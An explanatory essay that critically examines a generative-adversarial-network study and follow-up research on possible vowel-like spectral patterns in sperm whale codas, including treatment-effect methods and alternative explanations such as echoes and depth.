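Sperm whales exchange short series of clicks called codas, which biologists classify by the number and timing of the clicks. A "1+1+3" coda has two widely spaced clicks followed by three quick ones, and a "5R1" coda has five evenly spaced ones. Nobody knows which properties of a coda carry information for the whales, so there are no labels for training a probe to detect meaning.

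Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an Unknown Communication System by Latent Space Exploration and Causal Inference*, looked for candidate properties by training a fiwGAN on 2,209 codas recorded by tags attached to whales off Dominica. To avoid recordings in which whales overlapped, the researchers used relatively clean examples of the five most common coda types, which have four or five clicks. The generator's input consisted of five code bits and 95 random noise variables. They reasoned that with only five bits, the generator would use them for properties that matter most in imitating codas.

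#### Doses and effects

They tested the trained generator the way a drug trial tests a treatment. Each set of values for the 95 noise variables corresponds to a patient, and the value of one bit corresponds to the dose, with the other four bits held at 0. They drew 2,500 random sets of noise values and gave each set every dose from −1 to 12.5. A real patient receives one dose, so doctors can't observe what another dose would have done to the same person at the same time. This comparison is possible with the generator because the same noise and dose always produce the same sound.

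Let Yᵢ(t) be a measurement, such as the number of clicks, on the sound from noise set i at dose t. The average treatment effect compares this dose with a baseline dose t′:

τ(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ Yᵢ(t) − (1/N) Σᵢ Yᵢ(t′), with N = 2,500

If three noise sets give 4, 5 and 5 clicks at the baseline and 6, 5 and 7 at dose t, the averages are 4.67 and 6, and the effect is the difference, 1.33 clicks.

The size of this effect depends on the baseline, and for a generator there is no natural equivalent of giving no drug. The researchers therefore also estimated an incremental effect, which is the average change in the measurement per unit of dose:

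θ = average of ΔYᵢ(t) / Δt over all noise sets and doses

When the doses are evenly spaced, the intermediate values almost cancel, so θ is close to the total change divided by the range of doses. The table gives θ for each bit. The average frequency is the mean over the clicks in a coda, and the spread is the standard deviation across those clicks.

| Bit | Clicks, all doses | Clicks, doses from 1 up | Average frequency, all doses (Hz) | Average frequency, doses from 1 up (Hz) | Spread of frequency, doses from 1 up (Hz) |
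|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.028 | −0.082 | 62 | 129 | −10 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.079 | −30 | 11 | −10 |
| 2 | −0.039 | −0.087 | −45 | 5 | −31 |
| 3 | −0.007 | −0.038 | −45 | −9 | 21 |
| 4 | −0.046 | −0.083 | −54 | −15 | −22 |

Beguš and colleagues conclude that bit 1 encodes the number of clicks, bit 0 the average frequency (the spectral mean) and bit 3 how regular the frequency is within a coda. The result is clearest for bit 0. Raising bit 0 from 1 to 12.5 increased the average frequency by about 1,480 Hz, while none of the other bits changed that frequency by more than about 175 Hz.

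The case for bit 1 is less straightforward. Over the same doses it added about 0.9 clicks, but bits 0, 2 and 4 each removed about as many, so bit 1 differs from them in the direction of its effect and not its size. The researchers explain that the other bits level off at a shared value, and their plots support this for most of those bits. A shared decline could occur because extreme values make the sound noisier, which causes the click detector to miss more clicks. If so, the other bits serve as a control, like the random directions in editing experiments, and bit 1 adds nearly two clicks relative to them.

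Click timing showed a similar pattern. The researchers grouped the sounds by number of clicks, from 2 to 11. In every group, raising bit 1 brought the clicks closer together and made their spacing more regular. Real codas with many clicks are also quicker and more regular, although the training data contained none with more than five. The researchers take this as a sign that the generator had learned a hidden rule of whale communication. But its output has a fixed length, so extra clicks have to fit closer together anyway. Grouping by click number also undoes the randomisation, because bit 1 changes the number of clicks. For example, the six-click sounds at dose 2 and at dose 12 mostly come from different noise sets.

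#### How much the experiment establishes

The experiment is good evidence that changing a bit changes the generator's sound, because the noise is random and every noise set receives every dose. It is less clear that the generator relied on the same effects during training. Within what the study calls the training range, −1 to 1, the effects of the bits were mixed together, and bit 0's effect on frequency became distinct only at about 5. The true training range was probably narrower, since a fiwGAN's bits are only 0 or 1 in training. At −1, one of the two baselines, the output was sometimes pure noise, so any change from that baseline partly reflects the appearance of a recognisable coda. The columns for doses of 1 and above avoid this problem.

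Noise is also a problem at high doses. The researchers stopped at 12.5 because their measurements remained consistent up to that point, although the sounds were growing noisier. They measured frequency after filtering the sound to 2–16 kHz. Evenly spread noise in that band has an average frequency of 9 kHz, well above the main peaks of real codas, so added noise alone could raise the average. To explain the result, the noise would have to affect bit 0 much more than the other bits. Measuring the noise level for each bit would show whether it does.

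The method can only test properties that somebody has thought of and can measure automatically. If bit 0 actually controlled the number of peaks in the spectrum, or the typical sound of one particular whale, the average frequency might change too, and researchers would name the bit after the wrong property. Bits 2 and 4 have no name, perhaps because nobody measured the property they control.

The researchers repeated the click-number experiment on a second generator, trained separately with six bits. Again, one bit mainly controlled the number of clicks, though another had some effect. The original result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but biologists already knew that click number varies between codas. The researchers report no such replication of their new finding, which concerned frequency.

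### Vowel-like patterns in real codas

The result for frequency prompted Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues to search the recordings themselves. They reported their findings in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, which appeared in an early version in December 2023 and in full in the journal *Open Mind* in 2025. The study examined 1,375 codas, each recorded by a tag on the whale that produced it. They cut out the silence between clicks and placed the clicks side by side in a spectrogram.

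The researchers found two patterns, which they call a-codas and i-codas. Clicks in a-codas have one strong frequency band below 10 kHz, on average at 5,780 Hz. Clicks in i-codas have two, at 3,757 and 6,579 Hz. The names refer to vowels whose first two formants lie close together, as in [a], or far apart, as in [i]. Both patterns occur with the same click rhythm and in all ten whales that they analysed in detail. In some codas the bands also rise or fall from click to click, which the researchers compare to diphthongs such as the vowel of "my".

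In 78% of the codas, all the clicks had the same pattern. If 65% of clicks were of the a-type and each click varied independently, only about 12% of five-click codas would be uniform. The researchers take the uniformity as a sign that whales control the pattern. However, a coda lasts less than two seconds, and the whale's depth and position hardly change in that time, so anything that depends on them would also affect all the clicks alike.

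Depth is a serious alternative explanation, because it correlated with the frequency of the spectral peak (0.59). The air sacs in a whale's head shrink as it dives, which would change their resonance even if the whale did nothing to control it. But the researchers found both patterns at various depths, and one diving whale produced a falling coda followed by a rising one. Turning and rolling had almost no correlation with the peaks.

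The most widely reported objection concerns the recordings. In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, the marine biologist Luke Rendell calls the comparison to vowels "completely nonsense". He points out that each sperm whale click consists of several pulses in quick succession, which can produce ripples in the spectrum that look like separate frequency bands.

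Two copies of a pulse that arrive d seconds apart reinforce each other at frequencies spaced 1/d apart. The first two pulses of these clicks are about 3.1 ms apart, which gives ripples about every 320 Hz, much closer together than the two bands of an i-coda, which are 2,800 Hz apart. In their click-by-click analysis, the researchers also cut each click off before the second pulse arrived. But an echo 0.35 ms after the first pulse would produce the spacing of the i-coda bands, and the cut would not remove it. In water, that delay corresponds to an extra path of about half a metre, which a reflection within the whale's head or off its body could easily provide.

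The researchers' best evidence against such an artefact is a set of 17 codas recorded simultaneously by tags on two whales. The patterns in the two recordings matched almost completely, so they don't seem to depend on where the tag sits. An echo inside the calling whale's head could still reach both tags. That echo would be a real feature of the sound, but the whale might have no control over it.

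Even if the patterns are real, they only partly confirm the generator study. The recordings come from the same field project and largely the same years as the training data, so both studies could reflect the same peculiarity of the equipment or the whales. The generator study also measured a coda's average frequency, whereas the a- and i-patterns differ in their number of peaks. Counting the peaks in generated clicks while changing bit 0 would test whether the bit switches between the two patterns.

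Later studies have built on the two categories. *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pattern interacts with the traditional coda types. According to National Geographic's *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'*, a-codas made up half of the 1+1+3 codas and a larger share of other types, and they lasted longer than i-codas. The researchers argue that random by-products of clicking would not be so orderly, but by-products can be orderly if whales use different coda types at different depths. Smithsonian magazine's *Sperm whales seem to change their calls when ships are near* describes another 2026 study, which found that the patterns changed when there was ship noise. Noise can also hide a weak spectral peak, which would make an i-coda look like an a-coda.

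These results don't show that the patterns mean anything to whales. Training a fiwGAN rewards any variation that makes generated sounds realistic and that Q can recover. If someone trained one on telephone calls, a bit might well separate mobile phones from landlines, even though callers don't mean anything by that difference. The *Open Mind* article says that nobody has yet linked codas to things they might refer to, and that the patterns may have no meaning. Beguš goes further in a University of California news item by Spowart, saying the finding "suggests a complexity that approaches human language".

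Rendell also objects that there is no evidence of whales responding to the patterns. The *Open Mind* article includes a transcript of two exchanges between a whale called Pinchy and an untagged companion. In 17 cases, the two produced codas less than a second apart and both patterns were clear enough to label. They used the same pattern in 10 of these. Given how often each whale used each pattern, chance would produce about 8 matches, so the transcript doesn't show that either whale was responding to the other's pattern.
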